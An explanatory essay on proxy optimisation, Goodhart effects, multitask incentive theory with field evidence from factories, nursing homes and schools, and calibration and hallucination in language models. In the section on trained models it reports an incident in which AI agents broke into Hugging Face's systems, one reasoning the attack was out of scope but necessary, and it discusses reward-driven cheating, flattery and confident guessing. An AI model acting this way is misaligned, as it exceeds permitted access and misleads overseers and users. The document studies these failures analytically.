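A factory that averages 15 with a standard deviation of 2 has an expected reward of −4. Cutting the standard deviation to 1 raises the expected reward to −1, and the AI may do this by building spare capacity or taking control of its suppliers. A ceiling on the reward removes the pressure only when the optimiser is almost certain to reach it. A language model that already solves nearly all its training problems has little to gain by sacrificing anything else.

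### When the minimum is harmful

Driving a feature to its minimum doesn't necessarily make the overall outcome worse. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that the outcome in Theorem 1 may even be optimal. The blog post *All I know is Goodhart* gives the example of a factory that maximises the number of straight pieces of metal when its owner wants nails. We expect the owner to be disappointed, but someone whose goal was twice the number of metal pieces minus the number of nails would be delighted. Showing that maximising a proxy is harmful therefore requires some knowledge of what people value, beyond the fact that the proxy differs from the goal.

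Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's further condition is *compactness*. For every utility level *u*, the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint and have utility of at least *u*, ignoring the lower bounds, must contain its own boundary and not stretch to infinity. Loosely, a large enough change to the world in any direction either violates the resource constraint or brings utility below *u*.

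Compactness holds if and only if every subset proxy can do unlimited damage when the lower bounds permit it (their Theorem 2). Unlimited damage here means that for any utility level *u*, any subset proxy and any omitted feature *k*, there is a number *B* such that fully optimising the proxy brings true utility down to *u* or less if the lower bound of *k* is below *B*.

The argument from compactness to damage resembles the earlier proof. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among the feasible states with utility of at least *u*. Lowering *k* from that state and raising a counted feature gives a still higher score, as long as *k* can be lowered further. No state with utility of at least *u* can therefore achieve the best proxy score, and an optimiser that gets close enough to that score must be in a state with utility below *u*.

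In Neth's example, true utility is *x* + *y*. With *y* at zero, *x* can reach about 4.25. If *y* could fall to −10, *x* would still reach only 4.32, because 2^*x* cannot exceed 20. The optimiser would make this trade anyway, and true utility would fall from 4.25 to about −5.7.

This damage depends on the trade-off between features getting worse as optimisation continues. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's *sensitivity* as the utility added by a small increase in the feature, divided by the resources that increase takes. They show that, under some technical conditions, compactness holds if each feature's sensitivity falls towards zero as the feature grows. Neth gives an example where the trade-off stays constant. The constraint is *x* + *y* ≤ 5, true utility is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. Each unit of *x* given up allows one more unit of *y*, which adds twice as much true utility.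 Compactness fails, and maximising the proxy also maximises true utility.

Neth objects to using Theorem 2 to explain proxy failure because it shows only that optimisation would be disastrous if some lower bound were low enough, and actual lower bounds may not be that low. For example, a paper's significance can't fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell attribute the losses on their recommendation site to Theorem 2, but true utility in that example never ends below 14.1, however long the optimiser runs. The theorem also doesn't strictly apply to the example, because a sum of squares does not increase with a feature while that feature is negative.

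The other objection is that compactness excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If utility can never be below zero, every affordable state has a utility of at least zero, and these states extend to infinity once we ignore the lower bounds. Neth illustrates this by replacing *x* + *y* with 1/(1 + e^−(*x* + *y*)), which ranks all states in the same order but stays between 0 and 1. The proxy does just as badly by that ranking, but compactness no longer holds. Utility functions without limits also cause problems in decisions under uncertainty.

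Maximising a proxy can do real harm even when compactness fails and utility has no lower limit. A comment on *All I know is Goodhart* describes someone whose true utility is *x* + 2*y*, who faces the constraint *x* + *y* ≤ 20 and who maximises *x* without knowing that *y* matters. They start at (2, 10), with a utility of 22. Raising *x* to 10 uses spare resources and brings utility to 30. After that, they can raise *x* only by reducing *y*, and they finish at (20, 0) with a utility of 20, which is lower than at the start. Compactness fails here because giving up *x* to gain *y* would raise utility without limit, but this person gives up *y* to gain *x*.

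### Minimal and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two replacement conditions, both concerned with how bad it is for omitted features to be at their minimum.

*Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted feature above its minimum. By Theorem 1, the proxy's optimum has every omitted feature at its minimum. Together, the condition and the theorem prove only that some other feasible state has higher true utility.

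*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted feature starts above its minimum and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. When it holds, Theorem 1 implies that fully optimising the proxy leaves things worse than doing nothing. Actual Balance implies Minimal Balance, because the best feasible state is at least as good as the starting state and so can't have that feature at its minimum.

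Both conditions allow utility to have a lower limit, and they require much less precision about value than compactness does. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on which states are better than the starting state.

Neth's example satisfies Minimal Balance. With true utility *x* + *y* and the constraint 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, the best state splits the budget equally, so 2^*x* = 2^*y* = 10. Both features are then about 3.32, and true utility is about 6.64. The proxy's optimum is about (4.25, 0), which has a true utility of 4.25, about 2.4 units less than the best state. Neth calls this difference the *ideal proxy loss*. It would be worth sacrificing up to that much utility to find and maximise true utility instead.

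Whether Actual Balance holds depends on the starting state. Optimising the proxy from (3, 3), which has a value of 6, lowers the value by 1.75. Optimising it from (2, 2), which has a value of 4, raises the value by 0.25. The proxy, the constraint and the final state are the same in both cases. Optimising a proxy is therefore more likely to make things worse overall when the omitted quality was already high.

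Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion. By Theorem 1, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum, and the condition adds the judgement that such a state is worse than the present one. Its merit is that people can examine this judgement directly. Almost everyone would agree that a department whose papers were all worthless would be worse than the current one, no matter how many it published. It is less obvious that a language model that solved every problem but could not detect when it might be wrong would be worse than today's models, and the answer may depend on whether anyone checks its work.

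### Qualities that do not compete

Theorem 1 applies only if the features draw on a common resource, and qualities of a conversation or a piece of writing often don't. Suppose developers reward a language model for short answers and ignore honesty. Caveats and evidence against a claim make an answer longer, so the reward favours leaving them out. But "yes" and "no" are about equally short, so a false answer to a yes-or-no question saves no space and Theorem 1 doesn't apply. Rewarding brevity could therefore reduce the kinds of honesty that take extra words without affecting the others.

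If a counted feature *x* depends on an omitted feature *y*, optimising *x* can raise *y*, which is the opposite of the theorem's result. For example, under the limits *x* ≤ *y* and *y* ≤ 4, *x* can reach its maximum of 4 only if *y* is also 4. Similarly, if a student can't reproduce a proof without understanding it, an exam that rewards only the written proof will still encourage understanding.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a higher level of a feature uses more of the budget. The drift penalty in language-model training is also a kind of budget, but it penalises change in either direction. Under ideal reweighting, a quality unrelated to the reward stays at its starting level, as the covariance identity implies, and doesn't sink to its minimum. Theorem 1 is a better guide when qualities compete for something scarce within the answer itself, such as its length or the time a model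 spends on a problem.

### The short run

Even where features do compete, Theorem 1 describes only the final state. Neth acknowledges that it does not cover how long the optimiser takes or what happens on the way. From (3, 3), for instance, an optimiser could first use the rest of the budget to raise *x* to about 3.58 without changing *y*. True utility would climb from 6 to 6.58, very near the best possible value, before falling to 4.25. Another optimiser could go in a straight line from (3, 3) to (4.25, 0), raising the proxy and lowering true utility at every step.

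By the same calculation, if the optimiser starts at (2, 2) and uses the spare budget first, it reaches (4, 2), where true utility is 6, before true utility falls to 4.25. The person ends up slightly better off than at the start but loses most of what they had gained.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that, without any assumption about the route an optimiser takes, it could sharply reduce an omitted feature in the short run for a tiny increase in a counted one. In the worst case, the best decision is to switch it off immediately. They therefore also consider an *efficient* optimiser, which lowers omitted features only as much as it must to raise the counted ones.

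They prove a more encouraging result, Theorem 3, for this optimiser. Suppose the proxy counts the features with the highest sensitivities, meaning those that currently add the most utility per unit of resource, and values them as true utility would if the omitted features stayed fixed. Then, within some region around the starting state, any change that raises the proxy also raises true utility. At (2, 4) in Neth's example, *x* is four times as sensitive as *y*, so giving up a little *y* frees enough resource for about four times as much *x*. Increasing *x* in this way raises true utility until both features equal 3.32, then lowers it.

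This gives designers a reason to count what currently matters most, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell build on it when they propose that people keep revising the proxy. But people usually choose a proxy because it is easy to measure. A department that counts papers has not established that an hour spent writing more papers adds more value than an hour spent improving them, so it cannot rely on Theorem 3.

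The blog post *AGI is likely to be cautious* gives a different reason to expect a delay. It argues that Russell's extreme values follow only if the optimiser knows its environment perfectly. A highly intelligent agent trying to maximise paperclips would know its picture of the universe might be wrong, so it would put off irreversible changes and concentrate on learning more. One commenter replied that learning can itself take enormous resources, for example to build a telescope larger than any humans have made. Another objected that the post never examines whether the search for information would push variables to extremes. This caution also protects an omitted feature only while the agent thinks the feature might prove useful for the proxy, though people may value it for reasons unrelated to paperclips.

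### Two later models

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a pessimistic conclusion without using features or a shared resource. Its model has only a vast set of possible outcomes, each with a true reward. A designer gives the agent some information about these rewards, and the agent builds a proxy from it. A fully capable agent then brings about the attainable outcome that scores highest on the proxy. Harm comes from the designer having given too little information about that outcome.

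They prove a lower limit on how much information a safe proxy must contain:

bits of information ≥ *D*/*p*.

Here *p* is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which the agent could achieve any particular outcome. *D* is the KL divergence between two biased coins. In the simplest version, where every outcome is either safe or unsafe, one coin's probability of heads is the probability of a safe result that the designer requires, and the other's is the probability that an outcome chosen at random is safe. Dividing by *p* accounts for the designer's need to describe alternative outcomes. If only one outcome in a million is attainable, a designer who describes a single safe outcome has almost certainly described one that the agent can't achieve.

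Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the designer wants a safe result at least half the time. Then *D* is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, the length of a short novel. Marklund and colleagues expect real requirements to be far greater. They suggest that specifying one safe outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that the list of alternatives might have millions or billions of entries. These figures are illustrations, and how much the theorem matters in practice depends on them.

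The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so when we learn about one outcome, we learn nothing about the others. Reward models, however, are useful because they generalise from answers people have judged to answers nobody has seen. A second version of the theorem allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes but none between groups. Real values surely have more structure than that, but nobody knows whether they have enough to make a safe proxy practical.

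The same paper contains a result about limited optimisation called Goldilocks' Law. The agent maximises the proxy minus a penalty for drifting from uninformed behaviour, much as in language-model training. Under a mild condition, some combination of proxy and optimisation strength does better on average than uninformed behaviour, however little information the designer can convey. The theorem doesn't show how to find that combination.

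A proxy can also cause harm by rewarding a step towards the goal as if it were valuable in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study such proxies in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. In their three-state example, the agent spends most of its time in a common state with reward 0. It occasionally reaches an intermediate state with reward −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal has a large reward, but the agent can't remain there and returns to the common state.

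Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the agent waits 98 steps on average in the common state. A full cycle takes 100 steps and earns 99, or 0.99 per step. Now let the proxy give 5 for the intermediate state instead of −1. The cycle earns 1.05 per step on the proxy, but staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore stays there forever, with a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average. Any proxy reward above about 1.01 for the intermediate state would have the same effect.

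This proxy omits nothing, since it counts the goal at its full value. Only the competition in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model still applies, in this case for time, because the agent can be in only one state at each step. According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable when its high-reward states are hard to revisit and some state that leads to them is easy to revisit but has a reward well below average.

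Such proxies can easily arise from human judgements. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. Standard reward learning assumes that people judge only the steps they are shown, but people also consider where those steps lead. Marklund and colleagues prove that, when raters judge in this way and compare single steps, the learned reward for each state equals its long-run prospects plus a constant. In their three-state example, an agent that maximises this reward again gets stuck in the intermediate state if the goal is worth enough.

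In a 2018 experiment, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games with learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to climb a ladder on its way to a key. The learned reward was high at the top of the ladder, so the agent climbed up and stayed there.

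## How incentives treat work that is hard to measure

The theorem on omitted features describes an optimiser that maximises its proxy. An employer who pays for results can also choose how large a bonus to offer, and may offer none.

The management scholar Steven Kerr described the problem informally in *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975). One of his examples is a university that hopes for good teaching but rewards publications. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) modelled the problem mathematically in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*. They begin with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected the bonuses to make teachers work harder. Critics preferred a fixed salary because they expected teachers to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the tests. Standard economic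 theory could express only the supporters' view because it treated effort as a single quantity.

### Effort, noise and pay

In the model, a worker chooses how much effort *t*₁, *t*₂, … to put into each task. This effort is worth *B* to the employer and costs the worker *C*, both measured in money. The employer sees only a noisy signal of the effort on each task, *x*ᵢ = *t*ᵢ + error, where the error has variance σᵢ². If nobody can measure a task at all, its error variance is infinite. Pay is a fixed salary plus a bonus of αᵢ for each unit of signal *i*.

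Noise makes pay uncertain, and the worker dislikes uncertainty. With independent errors, the uncertainty costs the worker ½*r*Σαᵢ²σᵢ², where *r* measures aversion to risk. The salary only moves money from one party to the other, so the best contract is the one that maximises their combined gain,

*B* − *C* − ½*r*Σαᵢ²σᵢ²,

given that the worker will choose whatever effort suits them under that contract.

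With a single task, the best bonus is α = *B*′/(1 + *r*σ²*C*″), where *B*′ is the value of a little more effort and *C*″ is how quickly extra effort becomes more costly. The worker should receive the full value of each extra unit of effort if the signal is exact, and a smaller bonus the noisier the signal is.

### When tasks compete

Suppose a teacher has two tasks, teaching basic skills (*t*₁) and teaching higher-order thinking (*t*₂). Tests measure the first, but nothing measures the second. The teacher raises *t*₁ until the burden of doing a little more equals the bonus for it. Since *t*₂ earns no bonus, the teacher raises it only until doing a little more would start to feel like a burden.

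The two choices affect each other if effort on one task makes the other more tiring. Write *C*₁₂ for the amount by which an extra unit of *t*₁ raises the marginal cost of *t*₂, and *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ for the effect of each task on its own marginal cost. When a bonus raises *t*₁ by one small unit, *t*₂ changes by −*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂. The employer therefore gains *B*₁, the value of that unit, but also gains or loses through *t*₂, whose value per unit is *B*₂. Balancing these against the costs of effort and risk gives the best bonus:

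α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ₁²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

For example, let a unit of either kind of teaching be worth 4, let *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ be 1, and let *r*σ₁² be 4/3. The result then depends on *C*₁₂:

| Relation between the tasks | *C*₁₂ | Best bonus | Change in measured effort | Change in unmeasured effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They compete | 0.5 | 1.00 | +1.33 | −0.67 |
| They are independent | 0 | 1.71 | +1.71 | 0 |
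| They help each other | −0.5 | 3.00 | +4.00 | +2.00 |

When the tasks compete, the best contract still lowers the unmeasured effort, because the extra basic teaching is worth more than the loss. A fall in an unmeasured quality therefore does not by itself show that an incentive was a mistake.

If a unit of higher-order teaching is worth 8 instead of 4, the best bonus for competing tasks falls to zero. If it is worth 10, the formula gives a bonus of −0.5, which is a fine for good test scores. Teachers could avoid the fine without losing anything by letting scores drop, so in practice the employer should pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that paying no bonus can be best even when the test measures basic skills perfectly.

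### Why the best bonus can be zero

Their best-known result concerns tasks that compete completely for the worker's attention. How tiring the work is now depends only on total attention, *t*₁ + *t*₂, and not on how the worker divides it between the tasks. In their example, a builder is remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and the job is worth nothing if the builder gives no attention to these unmeasured qualities.

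The result also requires that the builder be willing to do some positive amount of work, *t̄*, without a bonus. In symbols, *C*′(*t*) ≤ 0 up to *t̄*, and *C*′(*t̄*) = 0. People often take some pleasure in their work and need extra pay only to work beyond *t̄*.

With no bonus, the builder works *t̄* hours and doesn't mind how they are divided, so the owner can ask for the best division. With any positive bonus for speed, an hour spent on speed pays more than an hour on detail and is no more tiring, so the builder spends every hour on speed and the job is worth nothing. A negative bonus removes all effort from speed and reduces the total hours. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

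Suppose the job's value is *t*₂(1 + *t*₁), where *t*₁ is time spent on speed and *t*₂ is time spent on detail, and the builder will work 9 hours without a bonus. The owner should ask for 4 hours on speed and 5 on detail, which gives a value of 25. A bonus of even one penny for speed reduces the value to zero, because the builder then spends no time on detail.

We shouldn't expect a penny to have this effect on a real builder. The collapse is sudden because the model's builder has no preference between the tasks. Most people would rather not do shoddy work, so the earlier formula, in which effort shifts gradually, describes them better. The condition about unpaid effort matters more, because a builder who would do nothing without a bonus would provide neither speed nor detail for a fixed wage.

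An employer can also protect an unmeasured task by changing how work is divided into jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when two workers divide many small tasks and one works more than the other, the harder worker should get the easily measured tasks, with strong bonuses, and the other worker should get the rest. A school, for example, could have one teacher for basic skills and another for higher-order thinking. But this works only when the tasks can be separated. Making clocks and making them well can't be assigned to different people, because a clock's quality depends on how its maker does the work.

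Employers can also restrict competing activities. The model implies that a salesperson on commission can be given more freedom to do personal business at work than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage, because the commission already draws the salesperson back to selling. Baskin's *In Nobel Prize lecture, lessons for managing employee incentives* reports that Holmström's advice in the 2016 lecture was "Don't incentivize competing tasks." One of the lecture's examples was Wells Fargo, where staff invented accounts to earn bonuses based on the number they opened.

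### Bonuses in Chinese factories

To test the model, researchers have to measure a quality that the employer doesn't, without the workers finding out. Hong, Hossain and colleagues did this at five firms in Fujian province between 2009 and 2012 (*Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, 2015). The 126 workers did simple jobs such as packaging clocks and alarms. Their firms counted each worker's output but inspected no more than 5% of the products and did not record who had made them.

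After a baseline period, half the workers got a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target. The other half got a letter that only encouraged them to work hard. The groups then swapped. Meanwhile, inspectors secretly checked every product and traced any defects to the worker responsible.

The bonus raised output by about 16% compared with the encouraging letter, and raised the defect rate by about 72%. Both figures are estimates from a statistical model of proportional changes. The raw average defect rate rose less, from 1.2% to 1.6% of all possible mistakes. Output rose even after subtracting defects, so whether the employers gained depends on how much a defect costs them. The encouraging letter alone raised output by about 9% over the baseline, with no significant rise in defects by the same statistical method, so the workers could evidently speed up somewhat without getting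 careless.

Almost all of the damage came from workers normally paid a flat hourly wage. Their output rose by 29% and their defect rate by 97%. Workers who already earned a rate per piece increased their output by only 3.7%, and their defects did not rise significantly. Hong and colleagues suggest that piece-rate workers were already near the limit of what they could produce. If so, they may have sacrificed quality long before the experiment. A new incentive may therefore appear harmless only because an older one has already lowered quality.

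Whether managers can see the quality of the work also seems to matter. An earlier experiment in one of the same factories found no loss of quality from a quantity bonus on tasks where managers could see the quality. Hong and colleagues therefore advise employers who can't reward a quality to at least observe it, and perhaps publish what they see.

### Ratings for nursing homes

Published ratings can work like a bonus because they attract customers. In 2002, the US government began to publish selected quality measures for nursing homes, first in six pilot states and later nationwide. Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that homes improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones. Lu found no evidence that homes had cut the resources devoted to quality, which suggests that they moved effort from the unpublished measures to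 the published ones.

Lu's *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?* compares 5,434 nursing homes in pilot states and other states before and after quality ratings began. Two of the five published measures improved significantly, including the share of residents with bladder and bowel problems. But government inspectors also check about 190 aspects of each home and issue a citation for each one below the minimum standard, and the ratings led to about 1.2 more citations per inspection, when the average was 6.7.

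The extra citations were mostly for unpublished aspects of residents' quality of life and of administration, while citations for unpublished aspects of care hardly changed. Lu suggests that some of this care involves the same work as the published measures, which would offset the competition for nurses' time. The homes may have been right to shift their effort if the published measures mattered most for residents' health. Citation counts can't settle this because they give a missing form and a serious failing the same weight.

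A quality can also go unmeasured for most of the year. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* reports that nursing homes improve in several important respects for an inspection, and that nearly all of these improvements disappear as soon as it ends. These temporary improvements distort the inspection ratings of each home's quality, but the ratings still predict which homes are better than others.

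### Teachers in Kenya and India

Two experiments with teacher incentives had different results. In Kenya, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied 100 schools, half of them randomly chosen for a two-year prize scheme. Schools competed on their average score in district exams, and pupils who missed an exam were given a very low score. Teachers at winning schools received goods such as suits and tea sets, worth 21% to 43% of a month's salary.

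Scores on the prize formula rose substantially, but about two-thirds of the increase came from more enrolled pupils sitting the exams. Pupils also did better on the exams used in the formula, though not significantly better on separate exams. They gained more on multiple-choice questions than on fill-in-the-blank questions. Teachers held more exam preparation sessions, but were absent as often as before and set no more homework. The gains on the formula did not last after the prizes ended.

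Much of this looks like teaching to the test, but unlike in the nursing homes, the broader outcomes did not get worse. The incentive put strong pressure on the measures in the formula but almost none on dropout, attendance, homework or scores on the separate exams, which all stayed about the same.

In a trial in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh, teacher bonuses also improved outcomes that they did not reward. Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, randomly assigned 300 rural schools to individual bonuses, group bonuses or no bonus. The bonuses depended on improvement in maths and language scores and averaged about 3% of annual salary. After two years, pupils in the bonus schools were ahead of those in the no-bonus schools by 0.27 standard deviations in maths and 0.17 in language. They also did significantly better in science and social studies, which did not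 count towards the bonuses. An earlier version of the paper, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2009), also titled *Teacher Performance Pay*, reported gains on both conceptual and mechanical questions.

The multitask model allows for this result, because a bonus for one task raises effort on the other if *C*₁₂ is negative, as in the last row of the table. Teaching one subject can also help pupils learn another, since a child who reads better can understand more of a science lesson.

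Muralidharan and Sundararaman add two reasons why bonuses might do more good in India, even when tasks compete for teachers' time. First, teachers were doing little work. On any given day, a quarter of teachers in Indian primary schools were absent and fewer than half were teaching. A bonus that gets teachers to work more can benefit pupils even if some of the extra effort goes to the wrong things. Second, preparing pupils for exams in India may not be very different from good teaching, so pupils would lose little if teachers replaced one with the other. The bonuses didn't improve teacher attendance. In interviews, teachers in the bonus schools more often reported setting extra homework, holding extra classes and giving practice tests, but classroom observers found no significant difference in teaching activity.

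Teachers' unused effort can't fully explain the difference, because about 20% of the Kenyan teachers were absent too. The size of the rewards doesn't explain it either, since 3% of a year's salary is about 36% of a month's. A more likely reason is how easily teachers could raise the score. The Kenyan formula offered a large reward for getting a pupil to turn up, and multiple-choice exams reward coaching. But the two schemes differed in many ways, so this is a guess.

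Neither experiment tested the critics' main prediction. The India experiment measured unrewarded outcomes with other tests, and the Kenya experiment used separate exams. Curiosity and creative thinking are hard to measure, so neither experiment measured them and bonuses don't reward them.

### From workers to trained models

In the October essay *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Acemoglu (2026) blames narrow measures for recent misbehaviour by AI systems. Reinforcement learning optimises imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement, task completion and benchmark scores, and Acemoglu argues that this produces "distorted" intelligence that cheats, flatters users and gives wrong answers too confidently. This is close to what the critics predicted about teachers.

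A language model has no wage to be risk-averse about, and training doesn't tire it, so it lacks both the risk aversion and the cost of effort that the economic model assumes. The missing risk aversion matters little. If *r* is zero, the best bonus becomes *B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂, so competition between tasks still lowers it, and the zero-bonus result never relied on risk aversion. The missing cost of effort is more serious, because in the economic model that cost makes tasks compete.

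In training with a drift penalty, the penalty can take its place. It is lowest at the starting model, just as the worker's cost is lowest at the effort they give without a bonus. For small changes in the average levels of two qualities, the penalty is approximately quadratic, and its coefficients come from how the qualities vary among the starting model's answers. Substituting them into the earlier expression gives

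−*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ = covariance of the two qualities / variance of the measured one.

Two qualities therefore compete in training when answers with more of one tend to have less of the other. This is the covariance rule for optimisation pressure in economists' notation. The first row of the table, for example, corresponds to two equally variable qualities with a correlation of −0.5. A teacher's tasks compete by default because the day has a fixed number of hours. A model's qualities may compete, reinforce each other or do neither, and developers have to look at its answers to find out which.

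Scarcity can still create competition for space within an answer, training steps and model parameters. Training steps spent on coding problems are not available for conversation, and learning one skill may disturb another because a model has a fixed number of parameters. But a limit that the model never reaches creates no competition. A developer could test whether a length limit creates competition by training two copies of a model with the same reward and different length limits, then comparing the quality in question.

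Workers may take more care when a manager is watching, even if their pay doesn't depend on it. But in training, a measurement affects a model only if it enters the reward or influences which version the developer keeps. So the advice to observe what one can't reward isn't a remedy by itself, though it lets developers track a quality without optimizing for it.

Acemoglu's main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible otherwise and its peers were doing the same. This fits the multitask model well. When a task can't be completed within the rules, finishing it conflicts directly with respecting them, and a reward for completion favours breaking them. But a single incident can't show that the reward caused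 the behaviour, which would require comparing models trained with different rewards.

Selection for reward produces flattery less uniformly than the essay implies. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, it made sycophancy more common on some prompts and less common on others.

Acemoglu also suspects that developers make matters worse by retraining all of a model's weights for each new skill, which may distort its performance elsewhere, though he acknowledges that nobody can be sure. He recommends confining models to narrow domains and using simpler measures that are harder to game. The first proposal resembles splitting a job between two workers and has the same limit, because a model that does only legal work still has to be both correct and candid about its doubts in the same answer. The drawback of the second is that simpler measures usually omit more. Checking only the final answer,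 for example, removes the reward for a persuasive style but also ignores the explanation.

### Developers as workers

The multitask model applies directly to AI developers, who have limited staff, time and computing power. Customers and investors can easily compare benchmark scores, user numbers and revenue, but it is hard for them to tell whether a model's confidence is justified or whether it takes their objections seriously. A benchmark table is much like the published ratings for nursing homes, and a company that competes on it has a reason to move its best researchers to whatever the table measures.

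Acemoglu compares this to social media companies, which harmed society by pursuing fast growth and a few narrow measures. Lu's findings on nursing homes suggest that good intentions may do little to prevent such problems. Nonprofit homes had fewer citations overall than commercial ones, but they responded to the ratings in the same way, improving on the measures the government published while neglecting some of the unpublished ones.

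## Calibrated uncertainty

Outsiders have trouble judging a model's confidence because a single answer can't show whether that confidence was justified. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain hasn't made a mistake if the day stays dry. But over many forecasts, anyone can compare the stated chances with how often it rained. People can therefore measure calibration wherever they eventually learn which statements were true.

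### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is *expected calibration error*. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) sort a model's answers into ten bins by stated confidence. For each bin, they take the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of correct answers. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers.

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 50% confidence, of which 20 are right. It is overconfident by 0.15 in the first group and perfectly calibrated in the second, so its average calibration error, weighted by group size, is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

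Calibration is different from both accuracy and informativeness. A model that is right 30% of the time and always claims 30% confidence has zero calibration error despite its low accuracy. A forecaster who always states the base rate, the overall frequency of the event, is also perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help distinguish one case from another. For example, a model that gets 60% of its answers right could state 60% confidence every time, or it could state 80% for half of its answers and 40% for the rest, and be right at those rates. Both policies have zero calibration error, but only the second helps a user decide which answers to check.

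Two other measures detect this difference. The *Brier score* is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. The constant figure scores 0.24 and the varied ones score 0.20. *AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for the constant figure and about 0.71 for the varied ones.

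A low calibration error can also be a coincidence. Damani and colleagues trained one model only to be correct, and it reported 85–100% confidence on every test question. It got about 90% right on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, so it looked well calibrated there. On harder questions, the same high confidence made it badly overconfident.

### Why right-or-wrong grading discourages doubt

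Many tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. A guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing scores better on average whenever *p* is above zero, even for a stranger's birthday, where *p* is about 1/365. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is why models still *hallucinate*, or state plausible falsehoods with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

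Developers use the same scoring as a reward in reinforcement learning, where the covariance rule gives its effect. If a share *s* of the answers to a prompt admit ignorance, and the others are right with probability *a*, the covariance between admitting ignorance and reward is −*s*(1 − *s*)*a*. This is negative whenever guesses sometimes succeed. If they never succeed, it is zero, though training on other prompts may still teach the model to guess on this one.

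The first stage of training, next-word prediction, has no such bias. It scores a model by the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word that came next. This is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that a model gets the best expected score by reporting its true probability. Kalai and colleagues point out that if a model systematically gave likely texts too much probability, scaling those probabilities down would improve its score, so training should remove the error. They reproduce OpenAI's charts showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards.

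A calibrated model can still produce false statements. If it has no information about someone's birthday, 1/365 is a sensible probability for each date, but to write a sentence giving the birthday it has to pick one. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts that follow no pattern, the error rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear only once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could get it to answer "I don't know", but not if the reward scores that answer as wrong.

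Kalai and colleagues then examined ten influential evaluations, including MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice exam questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions). Nine grade answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model scores replies from 1 to 10, but its instructions may still lead it to rate an admission of ignorance below a fair reply that contains fabrications. Because developers compare models by such scores, Kalai and colleagues expect little from another specialised hallucination test and want to change the scoring of the tests developers already care about.

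### Penalties with a stated threshold

Their proposal is to include a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs *t*/(1 − *t*). The expected score of an answer with probability *p* of being right is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*p* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*.

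With *t* = 0.75, an error costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance is worth 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2. Suppose a model faces 100 questions and has a 90% chance of being right on half of them and a 40% chance on the others. If it answers everything, it gets about 65 right and 35 wrong, for a score of 65 − 105 = −40. If it declines the harder half, it gets about 45 right and 5 wrong, for a score of 45 − 15 = 30. Answering everything still gives the higher ordinary accuracy, 65% compared with 45%.

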